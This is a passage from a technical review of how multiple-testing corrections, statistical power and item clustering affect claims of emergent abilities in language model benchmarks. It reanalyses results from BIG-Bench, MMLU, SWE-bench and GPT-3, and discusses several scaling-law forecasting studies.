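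In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) fixed the families of tests to correct together before looking at p-values. One part of the study compared every pair of five open models on four tasks, for a total of 40 comparisons. In 11 of them, the test had too few items for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. A Bonferroni correction multiplied the number of items needed by 2.11, which raised the number of comparisons with too few items from 11 to 14.

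Kotawala also looked at the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and corrected for either the 9 pairs of neighbours in the ranking or all 45 pairs. The paper reports that the test has too few items for four of the neighbouring pairs, whichever correction is used. But it overlooks a fifth pair, which needs 5,786 items without a correction and about 12,400 with the correction for 45 comparisons. The test has 12,032 items, which is enough for this pair without a correction but too few with the correction for 45.

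### Counting curves inspected by eye

The two people who labelled 67 BIG-Bench tasks as emergent chose them by eye, without p-values. *TACET*, a programming language that tracks statistical claims (Abuah, 2026), has a rule that fits this case. If someone chose results by looking at outcomes, everything they looked at counts towards the correction. Abuah compares a medical trial that reports on patients over 65 with one that reports on patients who responded to the treatment. Researchers can identify the patients over 65 from enrolment records, but they must look at everyone's results to know who responded. The two trials could report the same p-value, and only the record of how the researchers chose the patients would show the difference.

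By this rule, the family for BIG-Bench is every curve that the two labellers looked at, not just the 67 tasks they chose. Correcting only within the chosen tasks can have no effect. Suppose researchers keep the seven p-values below 0.05 from the table of ten and apply Benjamini-Hochberg to those seven. The largest, 0.049, is below 0.05, so all seven pass. The same happens with any list that contains only results below 0.05.

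For the seven tasks on Wei's list that come from individual papers, nobody knows how many curves the researchers looked at. A reader can still divide 0.05 by a jump's p-value to find the largest number of tests for which the jump would survive a Bonferroni correction. A jump with a p-value of 0.00001 would survive correction for up to 5,000 tests, and the reader can judge whether the researchers might have looked at more curves than that. A jump with a p-value of 0.01 would survive correction for at most five.

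### Tasks grouped in suites

Combining suites into one family can change the result, especially under family-wise corrections. Benjamini and Yekutieli give the example of a study of low-level lead exposure in children, which measured 35 outcomes in three groups: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and a set of language and reaction-time tests. A family-wise correction within each group left six significant outcomes, but a correction across all 35 left two. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure left nine in both cases.

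That stability has a drawback, because clear findings loosen the threshold for doubtful ones. Suppose a suite contains 100 tasks with unmistakable jumps and 100 with none. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% would pass all the real jumps and two or three of the other tasks. Only about 2.5% of all findings would be false, but every finding from the second 100 tasks would be. So a 5% false discovery rate for BIG-Bench and MMLU together doesn't guarantee 5% for MMLU alone.

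Researchers can instead apply Benjamini-Hochberg to each suite separately. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that testing in separate groups also limits the overall false discovery rate, provided the groups are large and none consists entirely of true null hypotheses. These conditions matter for small groups, because a group without any real jump still has up to a 5% chance of producing a false finding. Across 20 such groups, about one on average could produce false findings.

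Researchers can test whole suites before testing the tasks within them. The Simes test does this using the same thresholds as Benjamini-Hochberg, but a pass is evidence only that at least one task in the suite has a real effect. If two of four suites pass, the researchers then test the tasks in those two at 2.5% instead of 5%, to correct for having selected half the suites. If the suites are independent, this keeps the average false discovery rate across the selected suites within 5%.

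The suite-level claim is sometimes more sensible, for example if Chinchilla's 44 MMLU jumps all came from learning to answer with letters. Double counting can also happen between a task and its subtasks. A jump in three-digit addition raises the score of the BIG-Bench arithmetic task that contains it, and counting both as findings makes the list longer and its false share smaller without adding evidence.

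### Tasks scored on the same models

A suite tests the same few models on every task, so the results for different tasks are not independent. If the largest model's training run happened to go well, its scores could be too high on dozens of tasks at once.

Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Yekutieli remain valid when results on different tasks depend on each other. Benjamini-Hochberg does too if the dependence is positive. Roughly, this means that an unusually high result on a task without a jump never makes high results on the other tasks less likely. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that a single shared factor satisfies this condition if it pushes all results in the same direction and they are otherwise independent. Their example is a clinical trial in which one patient's general health affects every outcome. A lucky training run that lifts every task is the same kind of factor.

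The condition fails when researchers test every step of one scaling curve. If a middle-sized model scores too high by luck, the step before it looks too large and the step after it too small. With equal noise at each size, the two steps have a correlation of −0.5. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite earlier work showing that, for two tests with negative correlation, the error rate exceeds its limit only very slightly. The worst case comes from a distribution they describe as "quite bizarre". Researchers who want a guarantee can use Holm or Benjamini-Yekutieli, but in the 200-task example Holm would find only about three of the 20 jumps and Benjamini-Yekutieli about two.

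Even when a procedure is valid, dependence between tasks changes what its error rate means in practice. In the extreme case, none of 200 tasks jumps and all have the same p-value. Benjamini-Hochberg passes all 200 if that p-value is below 0.05 and none otherwise, so 19 searches out of 20 have no findings and the other has 200 false ones. The false discovery rate is 5%, as promised, but that doesn't help a laboratory whose search produced the 200 false jumps. Bonferroni would make an error in only one search in 4,000, far less often than the 5% it allows, but it would lose a lot of power.

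Davis and Walther use the IndBH procedure, which preserves statistical power by identifying which tests are independent. It is equivalent to Benjamini-Hochberg when all tests are independent and to Bonferroni when none are. Tasks scored on one model family are all dependent, so IndBH offers no gain over Bonferroni there. With three independent model families, its threshold could be at most three times Bonferroni's.

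Storey's estimate is much less robust. Storey and Tibshirani justify it for "weak dependence", which fades as the number of tests grows. Genes that act in small groups might meet that condition. A lucky training run affects every task, so its effect doesn't fade as tasks are added. If it raised every result by one standard error, only about 16% of p-values would be above 0.5, and the formula would estimate that 68% of the tasks had jumped when none had.

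### P-values that leave out the training run

No correction for dependence can account for a lucky run if the p-values leave out variation between runs. Suppose each task has 250 four-choice items, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, roughly the figure for BIG-Bench Hard tasks. When comparing two single runs, a test that accounts only for the choice of items would then have a false positive rate of about 18% instead of 5%. A Bonferroni correction for 200 tasks would still leave about five false positives on average, although it is meant to keep the chance of even one below 5%.

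Repeated runs solve this, but they make Bonferroni hard to satisfy. With three runs at each of two sizes, a test that shuffles the size labels can't give a p-value below 1/20. However large the jump, the test would need at least eight runs at each size to pass a correction for 210 tasks.

Shuffling the labels for all tasks together avoids this. For each of the 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups, the researchers calculate the rise on every task, in standard errors, and record the largest. If a task's actual rise is larger than every rise under the other 19 divisions, its corrected p-value is 1/20. The 210 tasks need no further correction, because each shuffle repeats the search across all of them and preserves the dependence between them. Huang and colleagues' permutation test on chat models accounted for their search in a similar way. Shuffling still tests only whether the larger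 models are better, not whether their scores depart from a smooth curve.

### What a missed jump costs

A strict correction misses some real jumps, which is a serious objection if one of them might be an ability to help with a cyberattack. Holm pointed out that accepting a null hypothesis is not a "discovery", because the procedure doesn't limit the chance of missing a real effect. In the 200-task example, a task starts with a 10% chance of having a real jump. Failing the Bonferroni test lowers that chance only to about 8.5%, so the failure gives a developer almost no reason to feel reassured.

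The 5% level is only a convention, and researchers can set it according to how serious each kind of mistake is. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that a higher level may be appropriate when looking for candidates for further research. The table compares four rules on the 200-task example. It assumes that a missed jump is 20 times as bad as a false alarm for a developer screening for dangerous abilities, and that a false entry is five times as bad as a missing one for someone compiling a list of established jumps.

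| Rule | Jumps missed | False findings | Cost to the developer | Cost to the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.20, no correction | 1 | 36 | 56 | 181 |
| p < 0.05, no correction | 4 | 9 | 89 | 49 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 13.4 | 0.3 | 268 | 15 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 16.8 | 0.05 | 336 | 17 |

The developer should use the loosest of the four rules, and the compiler should use Benjamini-Hochberg. If missing a real jump is 20 times as bad as investigating a false alarm, the developer should investigate any task with more than about a 5% chance (1/21) of a real jump, even though most of the alarms will be false. The ratios used here are invented, and a real developer would have to estimate them, but using a 5% error rate for every purpose also assumes a ratio without stating it.

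Researchers who need to limit the family-wise error rate can make it easier to detect jumps on the tasks that matter most. Bonferroni works with unequal thresholds as long as they add up to 0.05. A developer could name five dangerous skills in advance and test each at 0.005, leaving 0.025 to divide among the other 205 tasks. A jump on one of the five would then be significant at 2.6 standard errors, down from 3.5 with equal thresholds, while the bar for the other tasks would rise only to 3.7.

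A loose screen followed by a strict retest can avoid much of the trade-off. Screening the 200 tasks at p < 0.20 would flag about 19 of the 20 real jumps and 36 false ones. Retesting these 55 tasks, each on four times as many fresh items, with a Bonferroni correction for 55 tests, would confirm about 18 of the real jumps and almost no false ones. Spreading the same total number of items across all 200 tasks in a single round of testing, with a Bonferroni correction, would find only about 11. Retesting on fresh items can show that a score was high by chance, but researchers would also need new training runs to rule out a lucky one.

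## What corrections leave standing in published results

Nobody has corrected the full list of 137 jumps, but two 2026 studies applied corrections to published results for which individual answers were available. Both studies compare systems or prompts and do not test for jumps in scaling curves, so the share of their findings that survived does not estimate how many of the 137 jumps would. They show how many findings a correction removes when effects are large, when they are small, and when test items are not independent.

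### Step-by-step prompting on BIG-Bench Hard

Abuah re-examined the claim that models do better on BIG-Bench Hard when they write out their reasoning than when they answer directly. The benchmark's developers had released the answers of one OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, under both kinds of prompt. Abuah compared the two prompts on each of 6,261 items across 26 tasks, using McNemar's test, which counts only the items where exactly one prompt led to a correct answer.

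Without correction, the difference was significant on 21 of the 26 tasks. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure left 19 significant, and Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Yekutieli each left 15. Most of the findings survived even a strict correction because many of the effects were large.

In two of the original 21 significant results, the model scored higher when it answered directly than when it reasoned step by step. One task was about causal judgement and the other about humorous misspellings of names. Their p-values, 0.047 and 0.0498, were the largest of the 21, so they were the two results that the Benjamini-Hochberg correction removed. All 19 remaining results favour step-by-step reasoning. A two-sided test only shows that two scores differ, so anyone counting findings also has to check which score was higher.

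Wei lists step-by-step prompting as a method that helps only models above a certain size. Abuah tested it on a single large model, so the result supports the claim that it helps a large model but not the claim that it fails to help small ones.

### A coding leaderboard with 8,911 comparisons

Abuah's other case is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems from 12 code repositories. The public leaderboard ranked 134 systems, which implies 8,911 claims that one system is better than another (134 × 133/2). Abuah tested all of these claims on the 468 problems that at least one system had solved.

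The results depend heavily on what counts as one independent piece of evidence:

| Correction | Significant, each problem independent | Significant, each repository independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,835 | 6,987 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 7,808 | 6,813 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 7,361 | 2,038 |
| Holm | 6,616 | 0 |
| Bonferroni | 6,467 | 0 |

If the 468 problems are independent, 83% of the uncorrected findings survive even the Bonferroni correction. But problems from the same repository have a lot in common, and a system that suits one repository's code may solve many of its problems. Abuah therefore also ran a test that treats each repository as one unit.

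For each of the 12 repositories, this test subtracts the number of problems one system solved from the number the other solved. If neither system is better, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. There are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to assign the signs, and the p-value is the share of them that give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total.

The strongest possible result is that one system does better in all 12 repositories. Two of the 4,096 assignments are that extreme, the real one and its mirror image, so the p-value can never be below 2/4,096, or 0.000488. The Bonferroni threshold for 8,911 comparisons is 0.05/8,911, or about 0.0000056, so no comparison could have passed, however large the difference between the systems. With 12 repositories, this test can pass a Bonferroni correction for at most 102 comparisons. It would need at least 19 repositories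 to pass one for 8,911.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure still finds 2,038 differences because its threshold rises with the number of findings. At rank 2,038 the threshold is about 0.0012, which is above the lowest possible p-value of 0.000488. The threshold reaches that value only at rank 842, so if the leaderboard had contained 800 clear differences and no others, the procedure would have found none of them.

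Twelve repositories are too few to test 8,911 comparisons at the Bonferroni threshold, so the zero in that row is not evidence that the systems are equally good.

### Which unit to count

Individual problems are a reasonable unit for comparing how many problems each system solves in these 12 repositories. But a claim that one system is better at fixing software in general has to hold in other repositories, so the unit should be the repository, and the sample has only 12.

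Abuah tested the difference on 2,000 simulated leaderboards. Each had six systems with equal overall skill, but each system happened to do better on some groups of problems than on others. When the analysis treated problems as independent, 66% of the leaderboards still had at least one false finding after Bonferroni correction. The correction is meant to keep that figure below 5%, but it adjusts only for the number of tests and cannot fix p-values calculated from the wrong unit. With groups as the units, the figure was 1.6%.

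The choice of unit also matters on BIG-Bench Hard. Abuah combined all 26 tasks into a single test of whether step-by-step prompting helps. Treating the 6,261 items as independent gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹², while using tasks as the units gave 0.0000084. Both are significant, but the larger value is the better guide to whether the method would help on new kinds of task.

Kotawala measured this effect on MMLU-Pro, whose 12,032 questions cover 14 subjects. The standard adjustment multiplies the number of items needed by

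$$1 + (\bar m - 1)\,\text{ICC}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average number of items per group. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how similar the difference between two models is for items in the same group. Among the nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten, the median multiplier was 1.88. But the fourth- and fifth-ranked models differed by 6.6 percentage points mainly because of a few subjects, and their multiplier was 31.5. If questions were independent, 433 of them would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. With the adjustment, the test would need 13,621, more than it has. This estimate is itself uncertain, because it rests on only 14 subjects.

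Grouped items cause less trouble when a model's score rises from pure guessing. If the answer options are in random order, guessing right on one question about a passage doesn't make a right guess on another more likely, so the usual p-value against chance is still valid. Grouping becomes a problem again when smaller models already have some ability, or when someone claims that the larger model has a general skill and not just knowledge of a few topics.

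### The order of testing

All the corrections so far need the full set of p-values at once. Developers often test tasks one at a time, so Abuah also tried a sequential procedure. It starts with a budget of 0.025 and uses half of what remains as the threshold for each test. A significant result replenishes the budget, while a nonsignificant one halves it.

On BIG-Bench Hard, testing the tasks in alphabetical order gave 19 findings, the same number as Benjamini-Hochberg. On the leaderboard, with repositories as the units, testing from the top down gave no findings. The top systems are so similar that the first five comparisons were not significant. The next threshold was 0.00039, below the lowest possible p-value, so no later comparison could pass. Across 500 random orders of the leaderboard comparisons, the median number of findings was 28 and the highest was 302.

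The procedure also needs a complete record of failed tests. In simulations with 20 equally good models, its measure of false findings was about 1% when the analyst reported all 190 comparisons, but rose to 53% when the analyst left out the failed tests. A published list of jumps that omits the flat and smooth curves has the same defect.

### Which score gaps are large enough

Kotawala made 40 comparisons of open models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four tests, and called a gap "resolved" if it met the target of 80% power. To meet that target, the observed gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for ordinary significance.

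| Gap between two models | Comparisons | Unresolved | Unresolved after Bonferroni for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| More than 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |

One of the smallest gaps was a 0.46-point difference between two models on 10,042 HellaSwag questions. It was significant at the 0.05 level under one version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054). After correcting for even two comparisons, it would not be significant under either version.

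The 2.11-fold rise in items that Bonferroni requires for 40 comparisons comes from

$$\left(\frac{z_{\text{corrected}} + 0.84}{1.96 + 0.84}\right)^2$$

where $z_{\text{corrected}}$ is the number of standard errors needed for significance after the correction, here 3.23, and 0.84 is the margin that gives 80% power. By the same formula, correcting for 200 tests would take about 2.6 times as many items as a single test, and correcting for 88,000 would take about 4.35 times as many.

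Many reported jumps are larger than 15 points, and every gap of that size in Kotawala's data easily survived correction. But the smallest of the four tests there has more than 1,100 questions. It is much harder for a jump to survive correction on a BIG-Bench task with 32 or 50 items.

### How many tests a jump would survive

No published study gives corrected p-values for jumps of different sizes, but they are easy to calculate. Suppose the largest model in a family scores 40% on a task with four answer options. If the task has 50 items, the model got 20 right, and the p-value against chance is

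$$p = \sum_{k=20}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.25^k\, 0.75^{50-k} \approx 0.014$$

Since 0.05/0.014 is about 3.6, the result would survive a Bonferroni correction for at most three tests.

The table repeats the calculation for longer tests. Its last two columns compare the largest model with the next smaller one, assuming the smaller model scored 25% on the same number of items. All p-values are one-sided.

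| Items | p-value against chance | Tests survived | p-value against the smaller model | Tests survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.014 | 3 | 0.055 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 72 | 0.012 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.0000022 | about 22,000 | 0.0007 | about 70 |
| 250 | 0.00000013 | about 370,000 | 0.00017 | about 290 |

With 50 items, the score of 40% fails a correction for 200 tasks, which requires a p-value of 0.00025 or less. With 200 items, the same score easily passes that correction. The 200-item result would fail a correction for all 88,000 combinations of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench, but would pass one for the more realistic count of 6,600.

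Showing that the larger model beats the smaller one takes about twice as many items, because both scores are uncertain. The size of the difference in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.40-0.25}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.325 \times 0.675 / n}} \approx 0.226\sqrt{n}$$

where 0.325 is the average of the two accuracies. To pass a correction for 200 tasks, a score of 40% needs about 120 items when compared with chance and about 240 when compared with the smaller model. So a task with 200 items passes against chance and fails against the smaller model.

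These figures are for an observed score of exactly 40%. A model whose true accuracy is 40% will often score lower by chance, so on 240 items it would pass only about half the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, the test would need about 360 items.

An MMLU topic of average length, with 246 items, is borderline for detecting a jump after correction. If an analyst corrects for 171 tests (57 topics in three model families), a model would have to score about 39.5% on such a topic to be significantly better than a smaller model that scored 25%. On BIG-Bench's logical arguments task, which has only 32 items, it would have to get about 22 right, or 69%, if each item had four options.

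Testing for a jump takes more items still, because the smaller models' trend is itself uncertain. Suppose the trend is a straight line through two smaller models at evenly spaced sizes, with scores $y_1$ and $y_2$. The line predicts $2y_2 - y_1$ for the largest model, so the excess is

$$y_3 - 2y_2 + y_1$$

If each score has variance σ², a model's excess over the straight line through two smaller models' scores has variance 6σ² (1 + 4 + 1), compared with 2σ² for the difference between two neighbours. With two smaller models at 25%, a score of 40% would need about 630 test items to pass a correction for 200 tasks. With four smaller models it would need about 280, because they determine the line more precisely. Both figures assume that a straight line is the right curve.

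### Rises in GPT-3's published scores

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, gives enough detail to apply this calculation to real results. Each addition test had 2,000 randomly generated sums, and a set of word analogies from an American college entrance exam had 374 questions. The scores on CB, a language-understanding test, are all multiples of 1/56, which implies that its development set had 56 questions.

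| Rise | Items | Smaller model | Larger model | Standard errors | Tests survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, 6.7 to 13 billion parameters | 2,000 | 1% | 8% | 11 | Any plausible number |
| Three-digit addition, 13 to 175 billion | 2,000 | 8% | 80.2% | 46 | Any plausible number |
| Four-digit addition, 13 to 175 billion | 2,000 | Under 10% | 25.5% | At least 13 | Any plausible number |
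| Analogies, 13 to 175 billion | 374 | At most 55.2% | 65.2% | At least 2.8 | At least 19 |
| CB, 13 to 175 billion | 56 | 66.1% | 82.1% | 1.9 | 1 |

The scores of 1% and 8% on three-digit addition come from Ganguli and colleagues' account of GPT-3. The calculation treats the 1% as the score of the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

The rise on CB is the kind of result a search can turn up by chance. The six middle-sized models scored between 53.6% and 69.6% with no clear trend, and then the largest model scored 82.1%. The whole rise comes from nine more right answers. On a separate test set, the largest model scored 75.6%.

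The rise on analogies is a borderline case. GPT-3's largest model scores about 22 standard errors above the 20% expected from guessing. The evidence that it beats the 13-billion-parameter model is much weaker. If the gap was exactly ten points, the p-value is about 0.003, which would not survive a correction for 200 tests. Comparing the models question by question could change that, because if their results had a correlation of 0.5, the p-value would fall to about 0.00004, which would pass. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, the correlations between neighbouring models ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

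Wei and colleagues did not list either of these rises as emergent. They did list addition and subtraction, which they said emerged at 13 billion parameters for three-digit numbers and at 175 billion for four- and five-digit numbers. The addition results in the table would survive any correction for the number of tests. The sums were random, so grouped items are not a concern. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, since GPT-3's developers found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data.

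A gain can also easily be statistically significant without being a jump. The same paper reports GPT-3 results on five word-scrambling tasks with 10,000 items each. At an accuracy of about 40%, a rise of 3.4 percentage points between two models would survive a correction for 88,000 tests. Yet performance on most of these tasks grew smoothly with model size.

Whether scores on three-digit addition jumped depends on the trend expected from the smaller models. The next table extends a straight line through the scores at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, using three different vertical scales and the logarithm of model size as the horizontal scale.

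| Vertical scale | Prediction at 48 billion | Prediction at 175 billion | Actual score at 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 35% | 80.2% |
| Double logarithm of accuracy | 46% | 79% | 80.2% |
| Log-odds of accuracy | 86% | Over 99% | 80.2% |

On the plain accuracy scale, the largest model is 45 points above the trend. On the log-odds scale, which is the logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error rate, it is below the trend. On the double-logarithm scale, which comes from the formula for exact match on answers several tokens long, it is almost exactly on the trend.

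That close match is partly luck. Rounding in the two smaller scores allows the double-logarithm prediction to be anywhere from about 68% to 88%, and two points can't show whether the line is straight. Still, the rise that looks most secure after correcting for luck may not be a jump. More sums would not settle the question, but a 48-billion-parameter model trained by the same recipe could, because the three lines predict such different scores at that size.

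## What reanalyses of scaling curves find

GPT-3 has no 48-billion-parameter model to decide between those three lines, but researchers have trained other models with far more points on each curve. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their formula predicts a model's average error over many tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the results on 46 tasks and looked at each one separately. They judged that 18 tasks (39%) improved predictably, and they sorted the other 28 into five groups:

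- Inverse: performance falls as the model's loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: performance switches between rising and falling.
- Noisy: performance rises but varies greatly around the trend.
- Trendless: performance is flat, or too noisy to show a trend.
- Breakthrough: performance starts flat, rises abruptly and then levels off.

Only the breakthrough group resembles the jumps on Wei's list. Each of the other four groups contains at least one of the 28 irregular tasks, so at most 24 of the 46 tasks (52%) are breakthroughs, and the true share is probably much lower.

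Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves by inspection, arguing that researchers who disagree about particular curves might also disagree about formal criteria. That is a fair defence, but sorting by inspection provides no estimate of the false positive rate for the 39%, as with the hand labels on BIG-Bench. They did not test any curve for significance or correct for having looked at 46 of them.

### A flat start can count as predictable

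The formula behind the "predictable" group relates a task's error rate y to x, the model's loss on a held-out sample of text:

$$y = \epsilon - k e^{-\gamma x}$$

Here ε is the error rate of a very weak model, which on a multiple-choice test is the error rate from guessing. Accuracy above chance is then $k e^{-\gamma x}$. If γ is 3, accuracy above chance doubles every time the loss falls by 0.23. Six models, each with a loss 0.23 lower than the last, could score 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 points above chance. On a 100-item test, the first three would be hard to tell from guessing, so the curve would look like emergence.

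So some of the 18 predictable tasks could meet the 2022 definition of an emergent ability. The formula also has no ceiling at which accuracy levels off, so it would badly fit a task where accuracy rises gradually and then levels off, even though the improvement isn't sudden. In an earlier version of their paper, Lourie and colleagues described the breakthrough group as tasks that a sigmoid fits better, and a sigmoid can be steep or gentle.

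Performance on most of the suite tasks on Wei's list jumped at models with 70 billion parameters or more, about ten times the size of the largest model in this reanalysis. Some of the trendless tasks may therefore have been too hard for any of the 104 models to start learning.

### The same task with a different curve

Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, which had released models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 of that project's checkpoints on the same held-out text to plot both projects on the same horizontal axis. Three of the ten tasks had different trends in the two projects.

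On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in the first project, which used fewer answer options per question, and improved cleanly in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second project only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU scores rose in both projects, but with very different amounts of noise and differently shaped curves.

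Ten tasks is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, three changes out of ten would give an exact 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the share of tasks that would change category. But the three cases show that a curve's category can depend as much on the test format and the choice of models as on the ability being tested.

Even the text used to measure loss can change which models appear better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset did better at a given loss than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Plotting scores against loss is therefore safest for models trained on the same data.

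Software errors can also produce strange curves. If a test's answer labels are incorrect, a model that gets better at the real task can appear to stand still or get worse. Lourie and colleagues excluded SIQA, a test of social reasoning, because the first project's testing software contained incorrect answer labels for it.

### Checkpoints between model sizes

If performance depends mainly on loss, researchers can fill the gaps in a scaling curve without training models of new sizes. A large model partway through training has a loss between those of two smaller finished models, so its checkpoints supply the missing points.

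In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested 147 checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. The checkpoints came from six sizes of OPT, a Meta model family, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They plotted accuracy against perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Models of different sizes had similar average accuracy at the same perplexity.

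The researchers then picked out 12 tasks with steady improvement and 6 with a breakthrough. They calculated linearity and breakthroughness scores, but these were not sufficient to identify the patterns, so they checked the curves by hand. The 6 breakthrough tasks out of 74 (8%) are not an estimate of how common jumps are, because the researchers were choosing examples to study and did not classify the other 56 tasks. To save computation, they had also limited the 74 to multiple-choice tasks with fewer than 1,000 items, which leaves out written arithmetic.

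Average performance on the six breakthrough tasks improved steeply once perplexity fell below 8, which is a loss of about 2.1. Du and colleagues found a similar threshold of 2.2 on MMLU, but the match may be a coincidence because the two groups measured loss on different text.

Xia and colleagues report that on individual tasks where performance jumped between finished models, it improved smoothly during training. The two observations are compatible because the curve of finished models has no point between 30 and 175 billion parameters. Everything the 175-billion-parameter model learned on the way therefore appears as a single step on that curve, while the model's 32 checkpoints show gradual improvement.

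This is good evidence that widely spaced model sizes exaggerate jumps, but weaker evidence that no sudden change took place. Xia and colleagues judged smoothness by eye, and scores on individual tasks fluctuated a lot between checkpoints. On a task with 100 items, a sudden rise of five points would be indistinguishable from that noise.

### Pooling model families

Another way to get more points is to combine models from different developers. But developers get different amounts of ability out of the same training compute, so a pooled plot against compute is very scattered. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces compute with a measure of general ability. It reduces each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few numbers, called principal components, that capture most of the differences between models.

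They fitted curves to the weaker models and tested the predictions on the stronger ones. For tasks once called emergent, the components predicted performance much more accurately than training compute or model size did. They also registered predictions for future models, which guards against choosing a method because it happens to fit existing models.

The result suggests that many of these abilities rise in step with general ability, and that an ability that jumps when plotted against compute can rise smoothly when plotted against another measure. It does not quite give a developer early warning, because placing a new model on the horizontal axis requires its scores on other benchmarks, or a reliable forecast of them. Methods like this also usually fit their curves to some models that already score above chance, and prediction is harder when every available model still scores at chance.

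*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) measured very low success rates by having models attempt each question repeatedly until they got it right, so a success rate far below 1% no longer looked like zero. The study used a double-logarithm scale, on which exact match should follow a straight line. In one BIG-Bench category, which tests whether models can pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt, five of eight tasks departed from the line. On some tasks, improvement sped up as models grew.

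These departures can't come from having too few items to detect rare successes. But eight tasks from a single category are weak evidence about BIG-Bench as a whole, and a curve can bend away from a straight line without containing a jump. The study also showed mathematically that multiple reasoning steps, a proposed explanation for emergence, would make growth slower than the straight line predicts.

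### Forecasting scores that the curve has not seen

Predicting scores left out of the fit tests a scaling curve more strictly than fitting it to all the points. Owen (2024) tried this on BIG-Bench using training compute. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), compute predicted the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports a more optimistic result. A formula with only two constants closely fits the accuracy of models with up to 17 billion parameters, provided every model has the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. Gadre and colleagues deliberately varied that ratio, so part of the disagreement with Lourie and colleagues may come from mixing training recipes.

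In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a formula to predict how accuracy changes during training. They trained it on the records of 144 training runs, with 66 tasks each. The network predicts accuracy over the last 80% of a new run from the accuracy over the first 20% and the probabilities that run's model gives to a sample of text. Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve, a standard type of sigmoid.

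MMLU's 57 topics make up most of the 66 tasks in this average, and 51 of those topics are on Wei's list of emergent abilities. The table shows the average error on MMLU in percentage points.

| Forecasting method | Average error on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Always predict the average of earlier runs | 3.87 |
| Logistic curve, given the run's true later loss | 3.57 |
| Broken scaling law, given the run's true later loss | 4.00 |
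| Neural network without text probabilities | 2.11 |
| Full neural network | 2.02 |

The network clearly does best, even though the two formulas had the unfair advantage of being given the run's future loss. But most of the MMLU scores hardly vary, so every method's errors there are small, and even always predicting the same number is off by less than four points.

A small average error can also hide a missed jump. Suppose a model scores 25% for nine tenths of the forecast period and then jumps to 40%. A forecast of 25% throughout misses the jump, yet its average error is only 1.5 points, lower than the network's error on MMLU. Testing whether jumps are predictable requires the error at the jump itself, which Hu and colleagues do not report separately.

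The network gives an 80% range for each prediction, which could in principle be used to test for jumps. These ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores, close to the intended share. But about one score in ten should fall above its range by chance. With a Bonferroni correction for 66 tasks, a score would have to exceed the 99.92nd percentile of the forecast to count as a jump. The network estimates no percentile above the 90th, so its forecasts can't show that a score passes that threshold.

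Hu and colleagues also tested the network on 13 tasks held out of its training, and its error was slightly lower than usual. They chose the 13 at random from the 66, so about 11 were probably MMLU topics. The network had already been trained on dozens of other MMLU topics, which makes this a fairly easy test of generalisation.

These forecasts cover the rest of a training run that has already begun. They can help a developer decide whether to continue the run, but they do not show that the scores of finished small models would have predicted those of a large one.

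### Noisy curves and smooth averages

An irregular scaling curve is weak evidence that the underlying ability improves irregularly. Suppose five successively larger models have true accuracies of 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%. If each answers 100 items, measured accuracy will drop from one model to the next at least once more than 60% of the time. A reader who sees only those scores could reasonably call the task nonmonotonic.

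Adding test items would remove this kind of irregularity, but not irregularity from variation between training runs or from the shifting probabilities of wrong options that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found.

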